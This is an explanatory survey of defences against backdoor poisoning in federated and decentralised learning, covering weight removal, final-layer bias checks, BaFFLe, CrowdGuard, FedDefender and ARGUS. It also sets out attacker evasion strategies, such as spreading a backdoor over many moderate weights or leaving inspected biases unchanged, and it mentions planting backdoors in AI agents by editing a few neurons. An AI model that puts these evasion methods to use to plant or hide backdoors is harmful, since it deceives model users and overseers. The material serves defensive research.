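The first remedy is to normalise the model's inputs, for example by rescaling all pixel values to a fixed range. This prevents an attacker from using a trigger with pixel values far beyond those of any real image. But it does little against a trigger with ordinary pixel values, such as a small white square, and it doesn't directly limit the neuron inputs deeper in the network. Most of the protection must therefore come from limiting the weights.

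To do this, the server calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the weights in the last convolutional layer. It keeps the weights that satisfy

$$\mu-\Delta\sigma\le w\le\mu+\Delta\sigma$$

and sets all others to zero. The number Δ determines how far a weight may lie from the mean.

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and Δ is 3, so the server keeps only weights between −0.15 and 0.15. It would remove a single backdoor weight of 0.6 but keep twenty backdoor weights of 0.12. If every input is 1, those twenty weights contribute 2.4 in total, four times as much as the single large weight.

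Spreading the backdoor also makes the attacker's update slightly shorter. If these weights started at zero, the change would have a length of √20 × 0.12, or about 0.54, compared with 0.6 for the single weight. A server that caps the length of updates would therefore not stop the spread-out version either.

The server starts with a large Δ and lowers it in small steps, measuring accuracy after each step and stopping when accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Wu and colleagues plot results for Δ from 5 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.5. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a Δ of 3 removes about one in 370 and a Δ of 2 removes about one in 22, so ordinary predictions can get worse quickly as Δ falls.

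The method needs data only for this accuracy check. It uses the model alone to calculate the limits and remove the weights, so malicious clients have no reports to falsify. A client could also apply the rule to its own copy of the model, but, as with FLAIN, its accuracy check would not detect damage to classes missing from its data.

If the server has already pruned the layer, the cutoff depends on whether the pruned weights count towards the standard deviation. Suppose the server has pruned 32 of 50 channels and left their weights in place as zeros. Counting these zeros lowers the standard deviation in the example from 0.05 to 0.03, so a Δ of 3 allows only weights between −0.09 and 0.09. The server would then remove the twenty weights of 0.12 that it would otherwise keep, along with more of the honest weights. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether the zeros count, so the same Δ could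 be much stricter in one implementation than in another.

### Results of weight removal alone

Wu and colleagues tested weight removal without pruning on the same 18 MNIST label pairs. In a small network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, the server set only about 30 weights to zero. The average attack success rate fell from over 99% to 3.2%, and the rate was below 10% for 16 of the 18 pairs. Main-task accuracy averaged 98.2%, almost the same as before.

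Weight removal alone was not enough in a larger network with 20 and 50 neurons. The attack success rate still averaged 42.5%, and it was below 10% for only 3 of the 18 pairs. Results ranged from 0.3% when the attacker wanted 0s classified as 9s to 99.2% for 4s classified as 9s. (These figures come from the 2022 version of the work. The 2020 version by Wu and colleagues describes the larger network as showing no decrease at all.)

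Wu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor in the larger network used many redundant neurons, which can "dominate through numbers" without extreme weights. This corresponds to the twenty weights of 0.12 in the example. The choice of Δ may also have helped the backdoor survive in that network. If both networks used filters of the same size, the larger one's last convolutional layer had nearly eight times as many weights, but the server removed only about 4.6 times as many, and therefore a smaller share.

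These results explain why Wu and colleagues prune first. Pruning removes spare neurons, which should force the backdoor to rely on fewer and larger weights. Training a small network from the start would have a similar effect, but a network that is too small performs badly at its ordinary task, and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance exactly how small it can be for a new dataset.

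### Pruning, fine-tuning and weight removal together

The full defence starts with pruning, in the order set by the clients' votes. The clients then fine-tune the pruned model for about ten more rounds of ordinary federated training, until accuracy stops improving. Because malicious clients can restore the backdoor during these rounds, the server removes extreme weights last.

The table gives average main-task accuracy, then average attack success rate, both in percent. The MNIST figures for pruning alone come from separate training runs, and the range covers the two voting schemes.

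| Stage | MNIST, 18 label pairs | Fashion-MNIST, 9 pairs | CIFAR-10, 9 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 98.3 / 99.7 | 88.1 / 99.7 | 72.4 / 87.6 |
| Pruning only | 95.8 / 61.3–72.4 | 82.8 / 23.6 | 71.9 / 46.6 |
| Pruning and weight removal | 94.4 / 8.4 | 82.5 / 1.9 | 71.1 / 13.0 |
| Pruning, fine-tuning and weight removal | 96.9 / 4.7 | 86.4 / 6.4 | 71.5 / 32.7 |

Weight removal made a large difference and lowered accuracy only modestly. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor that made the model classify ankle boots as shirts still had a 93.6% success rate after pruning, but 0.2% after weight removal. Pruning lowered accuracy on that dataset by 5.3 points, and weight removal lowered it by another 0.3. On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and weight removal by another 0.8. On MNIST, the two steps together lowered it by 3.9 points.

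Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost accuracy on the two simpler datasets, leaving a total loss of 1.4 points on MNIST and 1.7 on Fashion-MNIST. It especially helped against the MNIST backdoor from 9 to 5. Without fine-tuning, accuracy in that test fell from 98.5% to 86.6% and the attack still succeeded 14% of the time. With fine-tuning, accuracy was 94.6% and the attack succeeded 2.8% of the time.

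On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning improved final accuracy by only 0.4 points but raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 32.7%. For attacks that made the model classify trucks as cats, deer, dogs or ships, pruning alone reduced the success rate to between 3% and 12%, but after the full sequence it was between 46% and 50%. The four malicious clients evidently rebuilt the backdoor during fine-tuning, using weights small enough to survive the final step.

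Wu and colleagues' claim that weight removal brings attack success back to its level without fine-tuning holds for their MNIST average but not for CIFAR-10. Their headline CIFAR-10 result, a drop of more than 70 points in attack success with a loss of less than two points of accuracy, comes from the version without fine-tuning. A defender would find it hard to know when to skip fine-tuning, because they can measure only accuracy, which improves while the backdoor returns.

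The size of the CIFAR-10 network is also unclear. The 2020 version describes four convolutional and three fully connected layers, while the 2022 version names VGG11, a standard network with eight convolutional layers, and reports the same results. Size matters because weight removal depends heavily on how many spare neurons a network has.

The full defence performed fairly well in other tests. Wu and colleagues compared it with Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that reconstructs possible triggers and uses them to repair the model. On MNIST, the attack success rate was slightly lower after Neural Cleanse (3.8%) than after the full defence (4.7%), but the model's accuracy was almost four points lower. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack success rate was 94.7% after Neural Cleanse and 6.4% after the full defence.

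Unlike pruning alone, the full defence still stopped most of the backdoors on MNIST when more than half of the ten clients were malicious. Wu and colleagues attribute this to weight removal not relying on clients' reports. In tests with 50 clients, five of them malicious, randomly selecting between 5 and 25 clients for each training round made little difference to the defence.

### Attackers who avoid extreme weights

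A malicious client can calculate the mean and standard deviation from the global model and keep its own weights within the likely limits while it trains. Wu and colleagues considered this attack and argue that an attacker who avoids extreme weights has to use more neurons, including dormant ones, which the server then prunes. They report that pruning greatly weakened the attack in their experiments, but give no figures.

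Pruning is meant to handle attackers who avoid extreme weights, and weight removal is meant to handle those who avoid dormant neurons. Wu and colleagues discuss the two kinds of evasion separately, but an attacker could combine them by spreading the backdoor over many neurons that ordinary inputs already activate. Such a backdoor is harder to train, because changing these neurons may lower main-task accuracy, but it seems quite feasible in a large network with plenty of spare capacity.

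Fang and Chen's independent test supports this concern. Three attacks survived both steps, although Fang and Chen removed outlying weights every few rounds instead of once at the end. Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights in the last convolutional layer during training, which made the backdoor harder to implant but lowered accuracy.

The fixed limits also don't account for how much a weight has changed, so they can catch an honest weight that is large and miss a backdoor weight that has changed a great deal but is still moderate. Outside federated learning, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in an AI agent, and reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that reliable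 detection requires the original weights for comparison. It also reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implants tend to make large changes to a few weight vectors.

A federated client can make similar comparisons with earlier global models, but it has no trained model that it knows to be clean. The weights also change in every round, and an attacker who poisons the model slowly can keep each change small.

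### Checking only the final layer's biases

A server that sees individual updates can compare changes more directly. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues proposed a check that uses only the final layer's biases in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (2025). The layer has one bias per class, so for CIFAR-10 the server examines ten of the model's more than half a million parameters. Inspecting so few values also exposes less about the client's data.

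Wilkerson and colleagues chose these biases because they differed visibly between honest and malicious clients in their experiments. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, suggests why. One training step over all of a client's data changes the bias for class c by

$$\Delta b_c=\eta\,(q_c-\bar p_c)$$

Here η is the learning rate, q_c is the share of the client's examples with label c, and p̄_c is the average probability the model currently gives that class. Suppose a malicious client has equal numbers of all ten classes and relabels half of its dogs as horses. Now 5% of its examples are labelled as dogs and 15% as horses. If the model still gives each class an average probability of 10%, training raises the horse bias and lowers the dog bias.

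The same formula shows why non-IID data cause problems. If 30% of an honest client's images are horses, the first step raises that client's bias for horses four times as much as it raises the malicious client's.

For each client, the server calculates the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of the bias changes. It accepts an update only if it meets all of these conditions:

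- The minimum is above the 75th percentile of all the clients' minimums.
- The maximum is below the median of their maximums.
- The standard deviation or the skewness is below its median.

Only about a quarter of clients can have a minimum above the 75th percentile, so the server discards roughly three quarters of the updates in every round. If 10% of clients are malicious, it rejects about 70% of the honest clients even if it also rejects every malicious one. Wilkerson and colleagues say this cut-off is meant to exclude clients with unusually large negative changes, but a cut-off at the 25th percentile would already exclude the most negative quarter.

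Wilkerson and colleagues also tested a hybrid that applies a second defence, the robust learning rate, to the accepted updates. For each weight, the server checks how many clients changed it in the same direction, and reverses the average change if too few agree. The table again gives main-task accuracy and attack success rate in percent. A dash marks a figure they do not state.

| Test | No defence | Bias check | Hybrid |
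|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network, 10% malicious | 79.5 / 91.0 | 73.7 / 8.3 | 74.2 / 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 network, 10% malicious | 85.1 / 43.2 | 77.9 / 12.4 | 78.2 / 8.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% malicious | 93.4 / 100.0 | 92.2 / 0.7 | 91.9 / 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger split among four clients | 78.7 / 66.0 | 72.8 / 4.5 | 72.6 / 3.8 |
| Handwritten digits, non-IID, 10% malicious | – | 94.2 / 0.8 | 92.6 / 1.6 |
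| Handwritten digits, non-IID, 30% malicious | – | – / 98.7 | 93.2 / 1.5 |

The bias check stopped most of the attacks but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six or seven points, probably in part because the server discarded so many updates from honest clients. Other server-side defences did better in some tests. Lockdown has each client train only part of the network and removes weights that too few clients support. On ResNet-9, it kept the full 85.1% accuracy with an attack success rate of 6.3%, but on the smaller CIFAR-10 network the attack success rate was still 69.5%.

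On non-IID data, the bias check worked when 10% of clients were malicious but failed at 30%. The robust learning rate alone also failed at 30%, with an attack success rate of 99.9%, but a hybrid of the two kept attack success to 1.5%. The bias check probably removed enough malicious updates for the honest clients to outvote the malicious ones that remained.

An adaptive attacker could easily get past the bias check by leaving the final layer's biases unchanged and training the backdoor into all the other weights. The minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the attacker's bias changes would then all be zero, which meets the check's conditions as long as honest clients' biases move in both directions. Wilkerson and colleagues tested ordinary and distributed backdoors, but not this attack.

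A server can make such evasion harder by not deciding in advance which layer to inspect. Abacha and colleagues measure how much the clients' updates disagree in direction in each layer, and examine the layers with unusually high disagreement. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does choose the layers in advance. In language models, it inspects only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, and compares each client's changes with the most recent ones from all clients seen so far. The method targets training on deliberately wrong words, not backdoors, and the paper explicitly excludes attackers who imitate honest changes in these layers.

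All three checks need the clients' individual updates, so they run on the server. A client can look for extreme values only in the global model, where averaging has already mixed the malicious update with the honest ones.

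## Comparing models by their hidden-layer outputs on client data

A client can also test a model by running its own data through it, without examining the weights. The simplest check uses only the model's predictions. In BaFFLe (Andreina et al., 2020), clients compare the errors of each new global model with those of earlier ones and vote on whether to keep it. However, an attacker can train a backdoor that barely changes predictions on ordinary inputs. CrowdGuard (Rieger et al., NDSS 2024) therefore compares the outputs of every layer, separately for each local model.

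### Voting on prediction errors

BaFFLe adds a vote to each round of training. After averaging the updates, the server picks ten validating clients at random and sends them the new global model, along with the last 21 global models that earlier votes accepted. Each validating client then does the following:

1. For every class, it measures two errors of each model on its own data: the share of its examples that belong to the class but receive another label, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class.
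2. It calculates how much each error changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, every such step becomes a point with 20 coordinates.
3. It compares the newest point with the earlier ones using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 is normal, and a much larger one indicates an outlier.
4. It votes to reject the new model if this factor is above the average for the last few accepted models.

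Suppose a client has 200 images, and the number of cars the model misclassifies usually changes by one or two per round. If that number rises from 3 to 10, and the model labels all seven additional cars as birds, the errors for both cars and birds will stand out. If at least five of the ten clients vote against the model, the server discards it and starts the next round from the previous model.

The server needs only the votes and the global model, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. But it cannot identify which client sent the poisoned update, and rejecting the global model discards the honest clients' updates from that round.

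The threshold in step 4 is low, and a single validator often raises a false alarm. When Andreina and colleagues let only the server vote, using its own small dataset, it rejected between 11% and 19% of honest models on CIFAR-10. Ten clients voting together rejected only 2 to 3%. Voting should reduce false alarms by roughly this much. If each of ten validators wrongly rejected an honest model 15% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, five or more would reject the same honest model about 1% of the time.

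Honest clients can also fail to notice a backdoor, particularly if they have few examples of the affected class. If n clients vote, n_M of them are malicious, and a share ρ of the honest ones misjudge the model, the correct votes outnumber the malicious ones only if

$$(1-\rho)(n-n_M)>n_M,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n_M<\frac{1-\rho}{2-\rho}\,n$$

Andreina and colleagues found that up to half of the validating clients (ρ = 0.5) could misjudge a carefully designed attack. At that rate, the method tolerates at most three malicious clients among ten voters, whereas requiring only an honest majority would allow four.

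The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. One malicious client submitted a scaled update in each of three rounds. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and none of the validating clients had such pictures. With the settings above, the clients detected every attack on both datasets.

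Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. With 11 earlier models instead of 21, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 31, the clients missed between 20% and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on how much of the data they held. Repeated poisoning without scaling would probably be harder to detect, because each round changes the errors only a little and every poisoned model the clients accept joins the history used in later votes.

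### Why predictions can stay normal

A model's prediction is the label with the highest score. Suppose a model scores a picture of a dog 9 for "dog" and 3 for "horse", and after an attack the scores are 7 and 5. The model is now much closer to predicting "horse", but its prediction is still "dog", so BaFFLe records no change.

An attacker can train a poisoned model until its own copy of the validation test shows nothing unusual. The model is less likely to pass the test on other clients' data, which the attacker cannot see. When Andreina and colleagues tested such attackers on CIFAR-10, a vote by clients alone missed at most 11% of the poisoned models, and a vote that also included the server missed none.

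BaFFLe did less well in later tests. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), four of ten clients attacked in round after round. BaFFLe lowered the attack success rate by about 25 percentage points on average but left it above 45%. In separate detection tests, it did better on text classifiers than on image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the image backdoors preserved accuracy on ordinary data, while the text backdoors caused more visible errors. But they used the shorter history with which BaFFLe had already failed on FEMNIST, so the settings may explain part of the poor result.

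Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10. Starting in round 100, they ran it for 30 rounds without attacks so that it could build up a history. An attacker who kept the poisoned weights close to the global model still achieved a success rate of 80%. In the same setting, CrowdGuard classified every model correctly as poisoned or honest, and the attack success rate was 0%. The global model was still improving quickly during these rounds, so its errors probably varied more from round to round and made the backdoor harder for BaFFLe to detect. Andreina and colleagues had started BaFFLe later, either in round 530 or after the model had passed 90% accuracy.

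### Measuring changes in every layer

CrowdGuard is based on the idea that a backdoor has to change how some neurons behave, even if the final label stays the same. In the dog example, the shift in scores from 9 and 3 to 7 and 5 must come from changes earlier in the network, and these changes can be measured on ordinary images.

The server sends all of the round's local models to every participating client, which tests them inside a trusted execution environment. The client runs each of its images through all the local models and the global model they started from, and records the hidden-layer outputs as well as the final output. Rieger and colleagues include every layer because an attacker who knew that the defence skipped some layers could hide the backdoor in them.

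For image x, local model m and layer l, the client calculates the distance between the output of the local model and that of the global model:

$$d_{m,l}(x)=\mathrm{dist}\big(h_l^{m}(x),\,h_l^{G}(x)\big)$$

Here h denotes the layer's output vector and G the global model. The client does this with both the cosine distance, which measures how much the vector has changed direction, and the Euclidean distance, which measures how far its end point has moved. If a local model doubles every value in the layer's output vector, the direction stays the same and the cosine distance is zero, but the Euclidean distance is large. An attacker therefore has to keep both distances small to avoid detection.

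These distances alone do not separate poisoned models from honest ones, because all training changes a layer's outputs. The client therefore divides each distance by that of its own local model, which it knows to be honest. It then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign:

$$r_{m,l}(x)=\frac{d_{m,l}(x)}{d_{\text{own},l}(x)},\qquad v_{m,l}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(r_{m,l}(x)-1)\,\big(r_{m,l}(x)-1\big)^2$$

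Suppose that the client's own model has a distance of 0.20 in some layer, and two other models have distances of 0.30 and 0.22. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.1. Subtracting one leaves 0.5 and 0.1, and squaring gives 0.25 and 0.01. The first model's deviation from the reference was five times as large as the second's, and is now 25 times as large. (Rieger and colleagues call the client's own model the "reference", which suggests that its distance is the denominator. With the ratio the other way up, the values would be about −0.11 and −0.01, and the first model would still stand out.)

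How much squaring helps depends on the reference, which is the distance of the client's own model. If that distance were only 0.05, the same two models would get values of 25 and 11.56, and the first would be only about twice the second. Squaring therefore works best when the client's own model has changed about as much as the other honest models, which is less certain with non-IID data.

The client next averages the values over all its images of each class. It keeps the classes separate because images of the same class produce similar outputs at each layer, and a change that affects only one class could disappear in an overall average. In the CIFAR-10 tests, CrowdGuard reads five hidden layers and the final output, so a client with images of all ten classes describes each local model with 60 numbers for each type of distance.

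### Removing the models that stand apart

Principal component analysis reduces these numbers to one per model: the model's position along the direction in which the models differ most. In the tests, this direction always accounted for more than 65% of the variation between models, and usually for more than 80%. Dividing by the client's own distance raised this share by about 10% on average.

If most clients are honest, the median position should belong to an honest model. If all of them are honest, the models above the median should be about as far from it as those below. Suppose five honest models have positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two poisoned models have positions 9 and 10. The median of all seven is 1. The models above it are 1, 8 and 9 away, an average of 6, while those below are 1, 2 and 3 away, an average of 2. Removing the two poisoned models moves the median to 0, and the distances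 on both sides are then 1 and 2.

Seven models are too few for a statistically significant result, but the procedure is the same with 20. The client compares the distances on the two sides of the median using a t-test for different means, a Levene test for different variances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any other difference in distribution, each at the 1% significance level. It also looks for individual outliers with a boxplot and by flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

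If any of these checks fails, the client sorts the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats the analysis on the remaining models until all the checks pass or it has removed almost half of the models. Repetition matters because the most conspicuous models can hide the others. If some attackers poison 30% of their data and others 10%, the first pass may catch only those who poisoned 30%. The client votes against every model it removed based on either the cosine or the Euclidean distances.

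False alarms are not rare for the procedure as a whole, despite the low significance level, because any one of five checks can start the removal. With the usual boxplot limits, about 0.7% of normally distributed values count as outliers, so a check of 20 honest models would flag at least one of them about one time in eight. CrowdGuard therefore also has to cope with honest clients who vote incorrectly. (Rieger and colleagues reverse the effect of the significance level in their discussion. A lower level makes the tests flag fewer models.)

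### Combining the clients' votes

Each client sends the server a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every model it considers benign, including its own. A simple majority vote on each model would be fragile when almost half of the clients are malicious. In a test where nine of 20 clients accepted every model, one honest client's mistake caused majority voting to accept a poisoned model, and two such mistakes caused it to accept two.

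The server instead combines the votes in two stages. It first sorts the lists into two clusters by similarity and keeps the larger one, which should contain the honest clients. This removes malicious clients whose lists are very different, for example because they accept every model. The server then adopts the most common list in the remaining cluster as its verdict. This method detected all the poisoned models in both cases above. It also did so when half of the malicious clients accepted every model and the other half rejected every model, an attack that defeated a version of the defence that used only the first stage.

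The second stage, which Rieger and colleagues describe as a majority vote, chooses between complete lists, so it needs almost all honest clients to submit the same list. Suppose that nine of the 20 clients are malicious and submit the correct list, except that they accept one poisoned model. If the first stage fails to separate them from the honest clients, their list gets nine votes, and at least ten of the 11 honest clients must submit identical lists to defeat it. The tests of the voting rules do not include a case where malicious clients submit near-copies of the correct list and honest clients also make mistakes.

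### Detection results

The default test used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, nine of them malicious, with a global model that had already trained for 1,000 rounds. Each client had 2,560 images, and the data were as non-IID as possible, so clients with different main classes shared no classes. The backdoor was again a car in front of a striped background, and the attackers poisoned 10% of their data. The figures are percentages for a single round of training.

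| Defence | Poisoned models detected | Honest models kept | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 | 61.5 |
| CrowdGuard | 100 | 100 | 0 | 62.0 |
| Clients check each model's accuracy | – | – | 100 | 61.2 |
| Auror: cluster the updates once | 0 | 100 | 80 | 68.4 |
| Krum: keep only the most central model | 88.9 | 0 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Median of each weight | – | – | 0 | 10.0 |

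CrowdGuard classified all 20 models correctly and kept main-task accuracy at 62.0%, the same as without an attack. The accuracy check, an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues, also has clients test individual local models on their own data, but it did not stop the attack. This supports the argument that predictions alone give too little information. Krum selected a poisoned model as the new global model. Taking the median of each weight removed the backdoor but left the model no more accurate than guessing.

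The attack success rates in this test probably rest on very few test images, so they are rough estimates. They are all 0%, 80% or 100%, and Zhang and colleagues count only 12 pictures in CIFAR-10 of cars in front of vertically striped walls. The detection figures are better evidence because they do not depend on these images.

Rieger and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. CrowdGuard still made no mistakes on less uneven data, on MNIST, against pixel triggers and label swaps, or against two backdoors at once. It also made none when attackers poisoned anywhere from 10% to 90% of their data, or when 49 of 100 clients were malicious. In the hardest case for non-IID data, each of ten clients had a different class and four of them were malicious. A client with only ships had to judge models trained on deer or trucks, but CrowdGuard still identified all four attackers. It also raised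 no false alarms in a test with 20 honest clients, 40% of whom shared the same main class.

The only exception came in round 0, when the global model had random weights. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted all the models in that round, including the poisoned ones. This contradicts their results table, in which CrowdGuard correctly identified 100% of poisoned models and 0% of honest ones, which means that it rejected all of them. They report that the attack success rate was still 0%, because a backdoor has little effect on a model that has learned nothing yet, and that CrowdGuard worked perfectly from round 1 onwards.

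The default test used adaptive attackers, who added a penalty to their training objective to keep their weights close to the global model. Rieger and colleagues also tried attackers who first trained an honest model and then trained the poisoned one to reproduce its hidden-layer outputs. This second attack was easier to detect, probably because the attackers could match the outputs only on their own data. When attackers gave the penalty too much weight, their models no longer learned the backdoor properly, and averaging removed what was left of it. In a further test, two groups of attackers poisoned different shares of their data, and CrowdGuard detected both groups.

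These attackers imitated honest models individually, but malicious clients could also coordinate. If half of them ended up above the median and half equally far below it, the three tests that compare the two sides would show little difference, and only the outlier checks could still detect the attack. Attackers would find this hard to arrange on data they have never seen, though perhaps less so when all clients' data are similar.

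### Testing models on the server

A server that can see the local models could make similar comparisons itself if it had suitable inputs. *FedDefender* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) generates random images on the server, so it doesn't need real data. The server runs each image through all the local models, records which neurons are active, and picks out the client whose pattern differs most from the majority. It repeats this with at least 100 images and counts how often it picks each client.

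Suppose the server uses 100 images and picks client 3 for 60 of them and clients 1 and 7 for 20 each. If the threshold is 50%, it ignores client 3's model and reduces the weight of clients 1 and 7 in the average by 20%. The other clients keep their full weight.

FedDefender lowered the attack success rate to about 10% in tests with 20 and 30 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The backdoor may have been entirely gone, since about a tenth of all test images belong to the target class. Main-task accuracy did not fall, and FedDefender raised hardly any false alarms when all clients were honest.

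But the test was easy. It had only one malicious client, which gained influence by claiming to have 20 times as many training examples as it did. Without this claim, the attack failed even with no defence. A server that gave all clients the same weight, as CrowdGuard does, would therefore have stopped it too.

The method might also have trouble with several attackers, because it picks only one client per image. If three attackers shared the picks equally, each would get about 33%, and none would reach a 50% threshold. With non-IID data, an honest client with an unusual class might well attract most of the picks. Gill and colleagues leave both situations to future work.

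Zhang and colleagues also run their check on the server, but with a small set of clean test images. They use the model's final output vector rather than its hidden-layer outputs. This vector contains the scores for all classes, so it gives more information than the predicted label. In the earlier dog example, it would show the scores changing from 9 and 3 to 7 and 5.

The server compares models by the distances between these vectors rather than by the vectors themselves. For each model, it calculates the cosine distance between the output vectors of every pair of images. If a model produces similar outputs for cats and dogs but very different ones for ships, the distances between cats and dogs will be small and those between cats and ships large. With 100 images from each of ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances per model. The server then measures how well the distances of any two models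 correlate. Because the comparison uses only these distances, it would work even for clients whose models have different architectures.

The last step uses the local outlier factor, as BaFFLe does, but applies it to clients instead of rounds. The server removes every client with a factor above 1.5, recalculates the factors for the rest and repeats the process. As in CrowdGuard, removing the most obvious attackers makes the others easier to detect. If the remaining clients are still unusually far apart, the server lowers the threshold. It judges what is unusual by the distances between clients in early rounds, so it has to assume that nobody attacks at the start.

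Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and two text datasets with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. With evenly distributed data, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.4% of honest clients and missed no attackers. With non-IID data, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.6% of honest clients and missed 0.6% of attackers. When four clients attacked continuously, the attack success rate was below 5% on every dataset. Accuracy usually changed little, but in one non-IID test on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 86.7% to 81.7%.

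These non-IID data were much less skewed than CrowdGuard's, because most clients still had examples of most classes. The attacks were also less tailored to the defence. One attack kept its updates close to those of honest clients, but this method does not examine updates. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who imitated honest output patterns would weaken the backdoor too much for it to matter, but they did not test such an attacker.

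The method requires the server to have clean images of every class, which Rieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. Clients could instead run the comparison on their own images, but a client with only ship images could measure only how a model relates those images to one another.

### Checking neighbours without a server

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages the models it receives, so it sees each neighbour's model. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, May 2026) relies on this access in its method, ARGUS, where each node uses its own data to check the models it receives and asks other nodes for a second opinion.

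ARGUS compares reconstructed triggers instead of layer outputs. When a node receives a model, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to one particular class. In the tests, this search needed at most one image per class. If the node finds a pattern that works often enough, it treats the model as suspect and checks whether the sender's other neighbours, which have received the same model, have found a pattern too.

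The node needs a second opinion because non-IID data cause many false alarms. A neighbour with mostly pictures of ships will send a model that readily classifies things as ships, and a search will easily find a pattern that makes it do so. Two nodes with different data will usually find different patterns in such a model, but if it contains a real backdoor, both should find something like the attacker's trigger. The node therefore rejects the model only if enough other neighbours report a similar pattern.

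To judge similarity, the node keeps only the strongest pixels of each pattern, 51 out of 1,024 on CIFAR-10, and compares their layout using a standard measure of structural similarity between images. Biswas and colleagues set the threshold before training by simulating pairs of random patterns, which gave 0.42 for CIFAR-10. A node that repeatedly rejects the same neighbour's models eventually stops accepting anything from it.

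The main tests had 16 nodes with three neighbours each, and two nodes were malicious. The attackers knew the defence and lied when other nodes asked them about a model. The table gives main-task accuracy and attack success rate in percent. Multi-Krum discards the models farthest from the rest. The ideal defence is given the attackers' identities and rejects only their models.

| Test | No defence | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Ideal defence |
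|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highly non-IID | 35.3 / 78.0 | 41.5 / 17.8 | 45.6 / 6.9 | 48.4 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately non-IID | 43.2 / 72.4 | 47.4 / 15.1 | 53.3 / 1.7 | 54.7 / 0.1 |
| FEMNIST | 69.4 / 99.8 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 72.8 / 0.0 | 73.5 / 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 28.3 / 46.9 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 | 48.2 / 0.0 |

The advantage over Multi-Krum is clearest on non-IID data. To protect the backdoor, the attackers ignored the models they received, so their own models drifted away from the others. This made them somewhat easier for Multi-Krum to detect, because it identifies attackers by how far their models are from the rest.

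Biswas and colleagues also tested what happens when nodes reject every suspicious model without querying their neighbours. This stopped the backdoor almost completely, but on the highly non-IID data the nodes rejected 82% of the models they received, and accuracy was 13 points below that of the ideal defence. Querying the neighbours reduced this share to 14%.

However, with three neighbours per node, a node that suspects a sender can get votes from only two others. If one of them is also an attacker, the result depends on the other. ARGUS therefore needs enough honest nodes in every neighbourhood, and an honest majority in the whole network does not guarantee this. It also searches only for small patterns added to an image, so it does not cover semantic triggers such as the car in front of a striped wall.

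## Reconstructing triggers on the client and patching the model

ARGUS uses reconstructed triggers to decide whether to accept a model. A client can also use them to repair one. The client adds the reconstructed pattern to its own images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model until the pattern no longer changes its predictions. If the search has found the attacker's trigger, or something close to it, this should remove the backdoor without pruning any neurons or weights.

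### Searching for a trigger

It takes a large change to an image of a dog to make a clean model classify it as a horse, but a few altered pixels may be enough if the model has a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains how Neural Cleanse uses this difference. For each label, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to images of all other classes. If nine of the patterns have sizes between 80 and 120 and the tenth has a size of 15, the tenth label is probably the attacker's target.

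Molina-Coronado searches separately for each ordered pair of a source class s and a target class t. The candidate trigger is a mask times a perturbation:

$$\delta_{s\to t}=m\cdot\gamma$$

The mask m has a 1 for every pixel that the trigger changes and a 0 for all others, and γ determines how much each of those pixels changes. The client adds δ to its images of class s and adjusts it step by step, without touching the model's weights, to lower a loss with three parts:

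$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_{s\to t})=\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{s\to t}),t\big)+\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),s\big)+\omega\,\|\delta_{s\to t}\|_1$$

D_s is the client's set of images of class s. The first part, the backdoor term, is small when the model labels the altered images t. The last part, the sparsity term, is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, multiplied by a constant ω, and it steers the search towards small triggers.

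The middle part, the clean term, is the loss on the unaltered images. Molina-Coronado includes it to preserve performance on clean data, but it does not depend on the trigger, so it has no effect on the search.

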